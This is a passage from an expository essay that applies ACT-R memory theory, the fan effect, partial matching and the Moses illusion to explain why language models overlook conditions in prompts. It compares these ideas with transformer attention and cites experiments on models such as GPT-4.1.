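where s sets the amount of noise and is typically about 0.4. With a threshold of −1, the program would retrieve a 1-1 fact from the table above 99% of the time and a 3-3 fact 96% of the time. With a threshold of 0, the figures are 92% and 64%. The same difference in fan can therefore appear as a slight delay or as frequent failure, which gives the fan effect and cue overload a common explanation. It is a rather loose one, since Anderson reports that the threshold has varied substantially from model to model.

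ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), a tutorial for users of the program, distinguishes errors of omission, in which nothing reaches the threshold, from errors of commission, in which a wrong memory has more activation than the right one. For the latter it adds a penalty for partial matches:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ + P Σₖ Mₖᵢ + ε

The new sum covers the requirements k in the retrieval request. Mₖᵢ is 0 if the memory meets a requirement exactly, −1 by default if it doesn't, and somewhere in between if the modeller has marked the requested and stored values as similar. P scales the penalty and is 1 by default, and ε is the noise. For example, someone who has learned "The titan is in the bank" may wrongly recognise "The giant is in the bank", because giants and titans are similar enough to make the penalty small.

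The tutorial shows both errors in one run of a program that recalls the digits 1 to 9 in groups of three. The second digit of the second group should be 5. With noise, the 5 had an activation of −0.241 and the 6 had 0.465. The 6 belongs in third place, so it lost 0.5 for the mismatch, but the resulting −0.035 was still higher than the 5's activation, and the program recalled the 6. Later, noise put the 9 at −0.594, below the threshold of −0.5, so the program didn't recall it. The program output eight digits and didn't indicate that a ninth was missing.

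In an item search, recommending a novel with an adult narrator would be an error of commission, because the search retrieved a book that fails one condition instead of the book that meets them all. The missing closing date looks more like an error of omission, in which the model doesn't retrieve the rule when it writes the last line.

Lebière, Anderson and Reder (1994), in *Error Modeling in the ACT-R Production System*, introduced partial matching because people who made errors solving equations usually applied the wrong rule, typically a neighbouring one, rather than failing to come up with any. Of the 56 errors on equations of the form x + a = b, 46 were x = b + a, the solution to x − a = b. In the earlier version of ACT-R, a memory had to pass every test in the request. Lebière and colleagues turned the tests into constraints that the program satisfies as well as it can, so a near match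 can be retrieved if it is strong enough to outweigh the penalty for mismatching.

Their volunteers also had to remember two, four or six digits while solving the equations. In the model, the digits and the parts of the equation share a fixed amount of activation, so a longer list leaves less for each element. People solved 95.2% of the equations with two digits in mind and 91.7% with six. They solved 96.9% of the simple equations and 90.8% of the complex ones, which took two steps instead of one. If each step had succeeded independently at the simple rate, people would have solved 93.9% of the complex equations, so the added chance of error from a second step accounts for about half of the drop. The rest could come from having less activation for each element, or from the general difficulty of keeping track of a longer problem.

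An ACT-R model can retrieve the wrong memory and still answer correctly if it checks that memory afterward. The tutorial includes a model of the fan experiment, which Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) still used as a test case in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*. Given the false sentence "The giant is in the bank", this model requests a memory using only one of the two words. It might retrieve a sentence about the giant in the castle, but it then compares both words in that memory with those on the screen and answers "no". The model in *An Account of Interference in Associative Memory*, by Thomson, Harrison and colleagues, is more lenient and answers "yes" even if the retrieved fact matches only the person or only the place. Its errors on false sentences come from confusing them with similar sentences it has seen. In an item search, ACT-R therefore predicts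 that a condition will be silently neglected only if a near match is retrieved and no later step checks it against all the conditions.

### What a missing condition costs

The equations also give the size of a full match's advantage over a near match. The following is derived from the model, not from experiments.

Suppose someone wants a novel that is set in Lisbon, has a child as narrator and is shorter than 300 pages. One novel they know meets all three conditions. Another has an adult narrator but meets the other two. Both novels get the same support from the setting and the length, so those terms cancel. If the two are equally familiar, and leaving the mismatch penalty aside for the moment, the full match leads by

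Wⱼ (S − ln fanⱼ)

where j is the condition that the near match lacks. The table shows this margin for equally weighted conditions and S = 3, a value chosen for illustration. The fourth column shows how many times as often the person must have used the near match to cancel the margin. The last column shows how often an equally familiar near match would win by chance, with noise of the usual size (s = 0.4) on both novels.

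| Conditions | Fan of the missing condition | Margin | Practice needed to cancel it | Near match wins by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.77 | 4.7 times | 21% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.23 | 1.6 times | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.38 | 2.2 times | 34% |
| 6 | 10 | 0.12 | 1.3 times | 45% |

With three conditions, a novel that lacks a narrow condition has to be much more familiar than the right novel to be retrieved instead. With six conditions, a novel that lacks a broad condition needs only slightly more familiarity, and noise alone is enough for it to be retrieved almost half the time. These figures assume only one competing novel, and a person who knows several near matches would retrieve a wrong one more often.

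If the conditions also act as requirements in the retrieval request, the mismatch penalty lowers the activation of a near match that completely fails one of them by a further 1 at the default setting, however many conditions there are. The margins in the table then become 1.77, 1.23, 1.38 and 1.12, and in the last row the near match would need about nine times as much practice instead of 1.3 times. Long lists of conditions are therefore fragile in ACT-R mainly when the conditions act only as cues, or when the penalty is small. A novel set in Porto might incur only a small penalty in a search for one set in Lisbon, so conditions with a close substitute should be easier to lose.

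Several predictions follow, and they are specific enough to test.

Broad conditions should drop out before narrow ones. This is hard to check because an item can meet a broad condition by chance. Many novels are shorter than 300 pages, so a search that ignored length would still often return a short book, and the per-condition rate for length would be misleadingly high. A fair test would compare the full match with equally familiar near matches, each lacking a different condition.

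If the conditions in an instruction share a fixed total weight, adding more should make the model follow each existing one less often. If the model instead followed or dropped each condition independently, that rate would stay the same.

When the search returns the wrong item, that item should tend to be a familiar one. For example, a famous novel with an adult narrator should come up instead of an obscure one that meets every condition. If the obscure novel were the famous one and vice versa, most of these errors should disappear.

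Emphasizing one condition should also weaken the others. If one of three conditions gets 0.6 of the weight instead of a third, the other two get 0.2 each and their margins shrink by 40%. Stressing the child narrator would then make the search more likely to return a novel set somewhere other than Lisbon.

To be retrieved, a rule's activation must reach the threshold. Even if the closing date is the only rule about the last line of the email, the weight is divided among everything the writer has in mind at that moment, so a long list of other rules could still push this one below the threshold.

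### Where the numbers become unreliable

The margin formula breaks down for very broad conditions. S − ln(fan) is negative once the fan exceeds e^S, which is about 20 for S = 3. A novel would then lose activation by meeting the condition, which makes no sense. Thomson and Lebiere, in *Constraining Bayesian Inference with Cognitive Architectures*, put the limit at six to eight facts for the usual values of S. They consider that reasonable for a single laboratory session, but in a model of long-term knowledge it would make most cues inhibitory. After they raised the problem at a workshop in 2012, the program gained an option that stops the value at zero. With that option on, a very broad condition has no influence on which item is retrieved, unless there is a mismatch penalty.

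Treating S as the logarithm of the number of memories would avoid the problem, because no cue can fit more memories than there are. A condition's strength would then depend on the share of memories it fits. Among 10,000 novels, a condition that fits 1,000 would have a strength of ln(10), or 2.3, the same as for a fan of two when S is 3. There is little evidence for choosing between these versions. Fisher, Fegley and colleagues (2022), in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, note that the theory accounts well for fans of one to four but that little is known about its predictions for fans of realistic size. In their simulations, a model that guesses when retrieval fails still answered within two seconds at much larger fans, provided the threshold wasn't too low, but its accuracy fell towards chance.

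It is also unclear which facts to count towards a cue's fan. When the students in Kwok and colleagues' study went on to learn where the containers were, their response times fitted the model better if each container's fan included the objects from the first lesson. Ten months later, when the students learned colours for the same objects, the old facts still seemed to count. The fan of "set in Lisbon" could therefore include every novel set there that the person has ever come across.

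S, F and the weights all come from fitting data. For another experiment in their 1999 paper, Anderson and Reder used S = 2.5 and F = 773 milliseconds. For any S that keeps S − ln(fan) positive, a broad condition has a smaller margin than a narrow one of equal weight, so the order of the predictions is more reliable than their size.

The broadest test of these equations with several cues comes from research on reading. When a sentence about a surgeon continues with "himself", the reader uses grammatical position and masculine gender as cues to work out whom the word refers to. If the sentence also mentions Jonathan in the wrong grammatical position, he matches only the gender cue. ACT-R predicts that he will slow the reader down, because two people now share that cue. If the word is "herself" and the other person is Jennifer, the surgeon (who readers tend to assume is a man) matches only the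 position cue and Jennifer matches only the gender cue. ACT-R then predicts faster reading.

Engelmann, Jäger and Vasishth (2019), in *The Effect of Prominence and Cue Association on Retrieval Processes*, tested these predictions against 77 published comparisons. The results appeared to fall into four patterns, and the standard model could produce only two. Many of the studies were small, so some of the patterns may not be real, but if they are, the standard equations are wrong. One possible error is the assumption that interference depends on the number of rivals and not on how active each one is. That assumption is also hard to reconcile with Anderson's finding that the farmer's well-practised fact was as quick to retrieve as the lawyer's. Engelmann and colleagues got a better fit with a revised model in which a prominent rival interferes more than a weak one and a cue can match more than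 one feature.

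## Whether attention works like human retrieval

ACT-R's predictions apply to language models only if something inside a model works like retrieval from cues. Attention is the obvious candidate, because it too selects stored material by how well that material matches a cue. The argument that conditions in a prompt should interfere with each other runs as follows:

1. Attention selects earlier tokens by their similarity to a query.
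2. The weights of those tokens sum to one.
3. Tokens with similar contents therefore compete for weight.
4. The conditions in a prompt should therefore interfere with each other, and more so as their number grows.

Transformers are designed to select content by similarity, with attention weights that sum to one. This design doesn't guarantee that similar contents compete or that conditions interfere with each other, so both claims need evidence.

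### The attention formula and the ratio rule

For each token it processes, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a query. It also computes two other lists, a key and a value, for every token it can draw on. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where q is the query, k the key and d the number of entries in each. The product qᵢ·kⱼ is large when the query and the key point in the same direction. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, treat the query as the retrieval cue, the key as the index to a stored memory and the value as its content. When they replaced the values from one prompt with those from another, leaving the queries and keys alone, models answered as if they had received the other prompt.

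The attention formula has the same form as Nairne's ratio rule, with the exponential of the score in place of the match between cue and memory. Each score is a sum over the entries of the query, so the effects of separate matches multiply, as they do in ACT-R. A feature that all tokens share equally has no effect because it cancels out of the ratio.

The ratio rule, though, gives the probability that a person retrieves one memory and not the others, whereas attention returns a weighted blend of all the items. If two instructions each have half the weight, the output contains some of both.

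How much other tokens reduce a rule's attention weight depends on their scores. Gong (2026) shows in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* that a token whose score exceeds that of K other tokens by at least Δ gets a weight of at least 1/(1 + Ke^(−Δ)). With a lead of 7, this minimum is 92% among 100 other tokens, 52% among 1,000 and 10% among 10,000. With a lead of 12, it is 94% even among 10,000. A long prompt can therefore dilute a rule's weight, but a modest increase in the rule's score offsets this. A competing token with the same score is more harmful because it takes as much weight as the rule, however short the prompt.

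Two rules that look alike to a reader compete for attention weight only if the model hasn't learned to separate them. Training determines how the model computes queries and keys, and it can make nearly identical sentences easy to tell apart if that helps the model predict text.

### Where the analogy with ACT-R is loose

ACT-R divides a fixed amount of activation among the cues, while attention divides a fixed amount of weight among the stored tokens. In an item search, the conditions are the cues, so in ACT-R each one counts for less as the list grows. The attention formula has no such limit, because a query can carry several features without dividing a fixed total among them. In rule retrieval, the conditions are stored tokens, so they share the weight with each other, the rest of the prompt and the text written so far. The prediction that stressing one condition weakens the others therefore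 fits rule retrieval better than item search. For example, a higher score for the closing date leaves less weight for the ban on superlatives.

That holds only within a single attention operation, called a head. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 144 heads across 12 layers, and each head has its own total weight to distribute. One head can put nearly all its weight on the closing date while another puts nearly all of its weight on the ban. Later layers can then combine this information.

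ACT-R also predicts response times, and in Anderson's experiment the cost of a high fan was almost entirely a matter of time. A standard transformer runs through the same layers for every token, so it can't take longer over a token when retrieval is hard. Competition that would delay a person by a tenth of a second has to show up in the model's probabilities or as an error. (A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can spend more tokens on a hard case, and can restate the rules as it goes. But it has to start doing so, whereas the human delay needs no decision.)

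People also forget, while attention can reach every earlier token still in the context. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with added memory limits to test whether this improved predictions of human reading times. Limits that depended on the content of the intervening words, as interference theories suggest, gave the best fit, but none was significantly better than ordinary attention.

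### Spread-out attention as a sign of interference

Psycholinguists have tested the analogy most directly with sentences such as "The key to the cabinets are rusty". The verb should agree with "key", but readers tend to find the sentence less jarring than "The key to the cabinet are rusty". In cue-based theories, "are" cues readers to retrieve a plural subject, and "cabinets" partly matches that cue.

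Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same interference inside GPT-2. They measured how widely an attention head spreads its weights by their entropy, −Σ a log₂ a. Entropy is 0 if all the weight is on one noun, 0.47 bits if it is split 90/10 between two nouns, and 1 bit if it is split evenly. At the verb, one head spread its attention more widely when a distracting noun matched the verb in number. GPT-2 also gave the wrong verb a higher probability in that case. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", only the effect on probability appeared. Ryu and Lewis caution that attention weights are not retrieval probabilities, and that it is uncertain which heads to examine.

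Attention heads in the same model can behave differently. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), Timkey and Linzen found one GPT-2 head in which a noun that matched in number drew attention away from the subject, but a noun that fit in meaning did not. Another head showed the reverse pattern, so measuring only one of them would lead to the wrong conclusion about the model.

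Averaging over heads avoids that choice, but the measured effects are small. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, averaged the heads in one layer of each model they tested. They chose the layer where the subject was most often among the five tokens that received the most attention from the verb. Even in that layer, this was true for only 48% to 69% of verbs, depending on the language. As expected, making the distracting noun plural in English raised entropy more when its form could also be that of a subject ("gardens", 0.095) than when it could not ("elves'", 0.002). In German, the corresponding increases were 0.007 and 0.008, both smaller than their standard errors.

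Attention entropy also predicts how long people take to read ordinary stories, even after controlling for how predictable each word is (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025, *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*). An increase of one standard deviation in entropy added 1.8 milliseconds to an average reading time of 335 milliseconds. The increase was 2.9 milliseconds for a transformer that uses a sentence's grammatical structure as well as its words. The correlation is reliable, but it leaves most of the variation in reading time unexplained.

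Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than similar attention, and models don't always behave like people. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven transformers on sentences like the one about the key. A plural distractor made the wrong verb about five times as probable, a strong effect like the one seen in people. They also tested sentences in which the distractor was the subject of the main clause and the verb belonged to a relative clause. People make the same errors in these sentences, but the models disagreed with one another and none reproduced the human pattern.

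Some of the similarities could also have a simpler explanation, which is that models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Dutch stories from earlier experiments on human readers. In one story, Megan eats a pear and, the next morning, "again" eats an apple. All the models tested gave "apple" a higher probability if the story had mentioned an apple that Megan did not eat. Either interference in retrieval or the tendency to repeat words could explain this result, and Takmaz and colleagues regard the two as closely related. The difference matters for a prompt full of conditions, because a general tendency to repeat words would make a model more likely to use the contents of a rule, not less.

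### Finding the right token and still answering wrongly

A more direct test of competition is to check where a model attends when it makes a mistake. Gong did this with the N-back task, in which the model sees a stream of letters and must say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. If N is 2, a matching letter three places back is a lure because it is in the wrong position. The 15 models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, got worse as N grew, much as people do. When N was 2, they typically accepted as matches 79% of lures from a neighbouring position but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

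When the models missed a match, they had usually still attended to the right letter, which suggests that attention weights weren't the bottleneck. The heads that contributed most to the task gave the target less weight than a neighbour in only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. Sharpening those heads' attention raised d′, a measure of how well the model tells matches from non-matches, by a median of only 0.05. Erasing half of the information about the identity of the other letters raised d′ by 0.60 and improved 42 of 43 combinations of model and N.

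So similar contents did compete, but mainly after attention had found the target rather than for attention weight. Information from other letters mixed with the target's and led to wrong answers. When models wrongly accepted a lure, their attention was on it, but a head searching for the current letter should attend there, because the lure has that letter and the target doesn't. A classifier that read the models' internal activations correctly identified 95% of these accepted lures as lures (again with N at 2). The models had computed the letter's position but answered as if they hadn't, which looks at least as much like recall without action as like retrieval competition.

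The budget did limit a transformer with one attention layer, although sharper attention did not improve that model either. Its d′ fell from 2.67 to 2.15 as N rose from 1 to 6. With a second layer, d′ was between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. The first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and the second can compare just those two letters. Language models have many layers, so it is risky to infer anything about a whole model from the fact that attention weights sum to one. However, letters in a stream differ greatly from rules in a prompt, and several rules may be harder to distinguish than two letters.

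### What fan could mean for a rule

In Anderson's experiment, the fan of "lawyer" was easy to count. The closest equivalent for a rule in a prompt is perhaps the number of rules triggered by the same point in the output. In the bank email, only the rule requiring the closing date is specific to the last line, but the word limit and the ban on superlatives also apply there. The fan of the last line could therefore be one or three, or even five if every rule in the prompt counts. Counting every rule, however, measures list length, which memory researchers keep separate from fan.

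Counting rivals by similarity may give a different number. If the email also had to give the date on which the account opens, "date" would belong to two rules, even though they might concern different lines. In attention, the rivals are the tokens that score highly for the query at that point. These could include tokens from the half-written email, so we can't count the rivals by reading the prompt.

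The tasks also differ in how much has to be retrieved. Someone asked whether the lawyer is in the park needs one fact, and the other facts about the lawyer only interfere. But a last line has to follow every rule about it. If it must give the closing date and end with a phone number, a writer who retrieves only the phone number rule has retrieved something relevant but still needs the other rule. ACT-R retrieves one memory at a time, so it would need a separate retrieval for each rule. Attention can bring in information about several rules at once, which helps here as long as the blend keeps them distinct.

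### The fan effect in language models

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, were the first to look for the effect in language models. They first gave each model a list of half the items in a set, such as birds, and asked whether a given item was on the list. Of the six model families they tested, only Mistral and SOLAR showed a clear effect. These models were less confident that a bird was absent if it was typical, such as a robin. Roberts and colleagues compare this to looking for a card in a deck. A person who finds the card is certain it is there, but a person who doesn't may have overlooked it, especially if it is a common card.

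They then gave those two models Anderson's design of 26 facts about people in places. Since a model has no response time, they measured the probability it gave to "present" or "absent". Fan made no significant difference when the person-place pair was in the list. When the pair was not in the list, both models gave a lower probability to the correct answer, "absent", if the person had a higher fan. The place's fan had a smaller effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR.

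This evidence is thin. SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral, so the two models are not independent. Roberts and colleagues also left out answers below a probability cut-off that they chose after seeing the data. They link the stronger effect of the person to Radvansky's work, but Anderson's volunteers showed a larger effect of the place for false sentences. A drop in confidence also isn't an error and, as Roberts and colleagues say, it remains unclear whether models fail in this way.

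*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) measured errors, mainly with GPT-4.1. With 32 facts about people in places, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% when each person and place appeared in one fact (a fan of one) to 91.5% when each appeared in two. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, were less accurate but showed the same trend. The study ran each of these two only once per condition, so it is hard to say how much of their results is due to chance.

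The larger experiment used invented names for objects and locations, so that GPT-4.1 couldn't rely on what it had learned in training. A single list contained 980 pairs with fans of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20. The model then judged 1,960 pairs, half from the list and half foils that recombined listed names into new pairs. Five runs with fresh names gave 9,800 judgements. All the questions in a run stayed in one growing context, so Cao and colleagues could compare early questions with late ones.

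| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 | First 280 questions | Last 280 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| Foils accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.3% | 74.0% | 91.4% | 67.1% |

GPT-4.1 still recognised the pairs it had seen but lost the ability to reject pairs it hadn't (foils). As the fan increased from 1 to 20, its average log-odds of accepting a foil rose from −4.7 (about 110 to 1 against) to 0 (even odds). A longer context had the same effect, though the experiment can't separate context length from the number of questions already answered. The model accepted foils about equally often after answering "yes" and after answering "no", so it wasn't just repeating its previous answer.

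Some of the change reflects a greater tendency to accept pairs in general, since the model also accepted slightly more of the listed pairs. It distinguished the two kinds of pair less well at a fan of 20 than at its best, but the decline between those points was not steady.

At the highest fan, 20, the list included all 400 possible pairs of the twenty objects and twenty locations. No new pair was left to serve as a foil, so the foils at that level must have mixed names from different levels or been made some other way. This makes the 52.5% figure less reliable than the trend. False acceptances had already begun to rise at a fan of three, where many pairs were unused.

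### How well ACT-R fits

People show part of this pattern too. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross that Cao and colleagues use for comparison, false acceptances rose from 9% at a fan of one to 22% at a fan of four, while correct acceptances did not consistently fall. In an earlier study by Wickelgren and Corbett, false acceptances rose from 3% to 7% between fans of one and two, but correct acceptances also fell, from 98% to 90%. The model behaves more like the people in Reder and Ross's experiment than those in Wickelgren and Corbett's.

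In ACT-R, false acceptances come from half-matching facts that no later step checks. A higher fan supplies more of these facts but gives each less activation, so whether errors rise depends on the noise. The prediction for listed pairs is clearer, because with Anderson and Reder's constants a fact's activation falls from 0.97 when both fans are one to −1.03 when both are 20. The formula is unreliable at such large fans, but it doesn't predict an increase. Contrary to the prediction, GPT-4.1's average log-odds of accepting a listed pair rose from 6.6 to 8.3.

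Cao and colleagues think a different family of theories, called global matching, fits better. In these theories, a person judges familiarity by adding up how well the question matches everything in memory, rather than by retrieving one memory. A foil partly matches two listed pairs if each of its names has a fan of one, and 40 if each has a fan of 20. Listed pairs gain familiarity in the same way, which would explain why the model accepted them more often too.

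Attention could produce this pattern even though its weights sum to one. Suppose that each matching token has a strength of 20 and that 100 other tokens have a strength of 1 each. Two matching tokens then get 14% of the weight each and 29% together, while forty get only 2% each but 89% together. A high fan would therefore hurt if the model needs one particular fact, but help if it only registers that the names have come up, because they would seem more familiar. This is only an illustration, as Cao and colleagues did not look inside GPT-4.1, but it shows that a fixed total of attention doesn't necessarily cause facts to be lost.

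Language models also differ from people in how they respond to repetition, which always strengthens a memory in ACT-R. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, had models classify the same nouns as living or non-living four times. All seven base models, which had only learned to predict text, became more confident. Two of the eight models trained further to follow instructions became less confident, which never happened with people. Most users give their instructions to models with this further training, so they can't assume that repeating a rule strengthens it as practice would. In Cao and colleagues' study, repeating one fact also did little to weaken the others, but this was a mild test because it strengthened only one fact out of 32.

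### From recognising facts to following rules

In these experiments, interference led the model to accept wrong combinations rather than lose facts. This is worrying for item search, because a novel that meets most of the conditions is also a combination of familiar parts. For rule retrieval, it suggests a different error from the one in the bank email. If rules interfered in this way, the model should put the wrong detail in the last line, such as the yield or the date the account opens. Leaving out the date altogether is more like failing to recognise a listed pair, which happened rarely and did not become more common as the fan grew.

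The evidence is indirect because it comes from a recognition test. A question such as "Is the lawyer in the park?" includes both parts of the fact, so the model only has to confirm that they belong together. When writing an email, the model has to recall the rule without such a question and then act on it, and a recognition test measures neither. Nearly a thousand pairs of meaningless names are also much harder to keep apart than five rules in plain English. The model tested, GPT-4.1, is well behind current models.

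When a model checks a finished draft, it does something closer to recognition. "Does the last line give the closing date?" has the same form as the question about the lawyer. If the email mentions 30 June in its second paragraph and ends with a polite phrase, the date and the last line are both familiar, and a model that judges by familiarity could wrongly confirm that the email meets the condition.

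## Searches with several conditions and the acceptance of near matches

Suppose someone asks for a novel set in Lisbon, with a child narrator and fewer than 300 pages, and receives one with an adult narrator. The search may have favoured that book because it fits the other conditions so well, or it may have returned the book as one of several candidates and no later check rejected it. Psychologists have studied both the search and the check in people, and some experiments on language models separate the two by giving the model the candidates in advance.

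### Adding cues or multiplying them

Suppose each novel has a strength for each condition, depending on how well it fits. If memory adds the strengths, a novel that fits two conditions well can still get a high total despite failing the third. If memory multiplies them, a strength near zero on any condition pulls down the product, so failing one condition is enough to rule the novel out.

The best-known theory that multiplies is SAM (Search of Associative Memory), which the psychologists Jeroen Raaijmakers and Richard Shiffrin published in 1981. In SAM, the chance that a search picks out memory i is

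P(i) = Πⱼ s(j, i)^Wⱼ / Σₖ Πⱼ s(j, k)^Wⱼ

where s(j, i) is the strength between cue j and memory i, Wⱼ is the weight of the cue, and Π means that the strengths are multiplied together. With a single cue of weight 1, this is the same as Nairne's ratio rule.

For example, an obscure novel might meet all three conditions, with a strength of 3 for each. A famous novel might fit the setting and the length with a strength of 6 each, but have a strength of only 0.1 for the third condition because its narrator is an adult. All weights are 1.

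| Rule | Obscure full match | Famous near match | Chance of the full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 6 + 0.1 = 12.1 | 43% |
| Multiply | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 6 × 6 × 0.1 = 3.6 | 88% |
| Multiply, but count a failed condition as 1 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 6 × 6 × 1 = 36 | 43% |

The last row corresponds to ACT-R when the conditions serve only as cues. ACT-R adds activations, which is equivalent to multiplying strengths. A cue that doesn't fit adds nothing, which is equivalent to multiplying by 1. Multiplication therefore produces a veto only if the strength of a failed condition is low enough. In ACT-R, the veto has to come from the mismatch penalty.

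The rules also respond differently to longer lists of conditions. Suppose the full match has a strength of 3 on every condition, and the near match has the same strengths except for a single 0.1. Under addition, the full match wins 60% of the time with three conditions and 53% with ten. Under multiplication, it wins 97% of the time in both cases, because the failed condition always divides the near match's product by 30. But if the conditions have to share a total weight of 1, the full match wins under multiplication only 76% of the time with three conditions and 58% with ten. Limited attention can therefore remove most of a failed condition's power to rule out a near match.

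### Two weak cues together

People can be very good at combining cues. Rubin and Wallace (1989), in *Rhyme and Reason*, asked students for words that fit a rhyme, a category or both, such as a colour that rhymes with "ed". The students had not studied a list and had ten seconds for each answer. Across 110 target words, they gave the target 19% of the time for the rhyme alone, 14% for the category alone and 97% for the two together. If each cue had contributed separately, the two together would have produced the target at most about 33% of the time.

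A second experiment paired a rhyme with an associated word, as in "brought to mind by *mirror*, rhymes with *pass*" for the target *glass*. Earlier data suggested that each cue alone would produce the target about 5.5% of the time, but together they produced it 87% of the time.

Rubin and Wallace attribute the jump to the smaller number of words that remain possible when the cues are combined. Fifty students gave on average 11 different answers to a rhyme and 12 to a category, but only 1.3 to the pair. The strength of each cue alone was a poor guide to their strength together. In some pairs, each cue had a 3% chance of producing the target word alone, but the two had a 100% chance together. Other pairs were moderately effective both alone and together.

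Adding cue strengths can't produce these results. Suppose 11 words fit the rhyme, 12 fit the category, and only one, the target, fits both. If a word gets a strength of 1 for each cue it fits and the strengths add up, the target has 2 and the other 21 words have 1 each, so the target's chance of being retrieved is 2/23, or 9%. If the strengths multiply, and a word gets 0.01 for a cue it fails, the target's chance is 1/1.21, or 83%. With S = 3 and the usual noise, ACT-R does about as badly as addition when it has no mismatch penalty, giving the target a chance of about 7%. The default penalty raises this only to about 31%.

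However, people may not have combined the cues in a single act of retrieval. Ten seconds is long enough to run through the colours and stop at one that rhymes with "ed". One cue would then generate candidates and the other would test them, without memory multiplying anything. In an earlier experiment by Watkins and Tulving, the second cue for a studied word was much more effective when the first cue appeared again beside it. People then recalled 62% of the words, compared with the 47% predicted by a calculation that treated the cues as independent. This result doesn't decide between the explanations either, because multiplying and generating and testing both depend on having the two cues at once.

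Most random combinations of a rhyme and a category have no answer. Rubin and Wallace compared 45 rhymes with 45 categories in published lists of people's answers, and only 38 of the 2,025 pairings had a word in common, with exactly one word in each case. A search for an item with arbitrary conditions can therefore easily become a forced choice.

### The Moses illusion

People are less reliable when the cues point to a familiar fact and one of them is false. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the ark, most people say "two", even if they know that Noah built it. In 1991 Lynne Reder and G. W. Kusbit tried to find out where the error occurs, and considered four explanations. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarises these explanations and the evidence on each.

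People were faster and made fewer mistakes when they only had to answer the gist of a question than when they had to report errors in it. This contradicts the first explanation of the Moses illusion, that people notice the wrong name but politely answer the question the speaker meant. If that were so, ignoring the error would take an extra step, and reporting it should be easier. The illusion also occurs when people judge whether a statement is true, and Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, found that it persists in a multiple-choice format.

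When people missed the error, they spent as long on the name as when they caught it, or slightly longer. This is evidence against the explanation that they never properly read the name, since they should then have spent less time on it. Retrieving an incomplete version of the story doesn't seem to explain the misses either. When people studied the relevant facts beforehand, they answered faster and knew more of the answers, but they didn't detect more of the errors.

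That left the comparison between question and memory. Reder and Kusbit concluded that people check only whether each term overlaps enough with the rest, so Moses passes because he is also a figure from the Bible. Kamas and colleagues add that Nixon would never pass. Reder and Kusbit reached their conclusion by ruling out alternatives, so it is weaker if they missed any. Similarity in meaning may not be the only overlap that matters. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes people accepting a question about Louis Armstrong's famous line when he first set foot on the moon. The jazz musician has little in common with Neil Armstrong apart from being a famous American with the same surname.

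People tend to accept the question when it names Moses instead of Noah but not when it names Nixon, and multiplying the cues explains this more easily than adding them. Reder's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University offers an additive kind of explanation, in which activation from the other parts of the question hides the mismatch. But the animals and the ark support the story equally strongly with either wrong name, so addition can explain the difference only if the threshold for accepting a question happens to fall between the totals for Moses and Nixon. Multiplication can explain it if Moses keeps, say, half of Noah's strength as a cue and Nixon keeps almost none. On either account, the conditions most at risk are those with a close substitute, as ACT-R's mismatch penalty also implies.

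Emphasis doesn't clearly make people better at checking. Kamas and colleagues had students study the true facts first, with either the critical name in capitals ("NOAH took two animals"), the answer in capitals ("Noah took TWO animals"), or neither. The students later overlooked 24% of the errors when the name had been in capitals, 29% when nothing had been, and 33% when the answer had been. But with the name in capitals, they also did slightly worse on sound questions. A measure of how well they told false questions from sound ones hardly changed (0.90, 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect). The emphasis seems to have made them more inclined to object to any question, though that shift fell just short of statistical significance.

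People who fall for the Moses illusion may still have some sense that something is wrong. Three experiments in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, 2025) count against the common account that these people notice nothing wrong and that only slow deliberation can correct their first answer.

The Moses illusion is evidence that people check loosely, but not that they would give someone a book that doesn't meet one of their conditions. People who answer "two" to the Moses question are correctly answering the question the speaker evidently meant to ask, whereas a reader who asks for a child narrator hasn't misspoken.

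### Book searches with and without a list

In the human experiments, it is hard to tell a failed search from a failed check. *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) separates the two in language models by varying whether the model has to find the candidates itself. It contains 12,989 requests for all the books by a given author that meet one or two further conditions, such as all of Toni Morrison's books first published between 1970 and 1980. The conditions concern the year of publication, the title's first or last letter, the number of words in the title, or whether the title contains the name of a person or a city.

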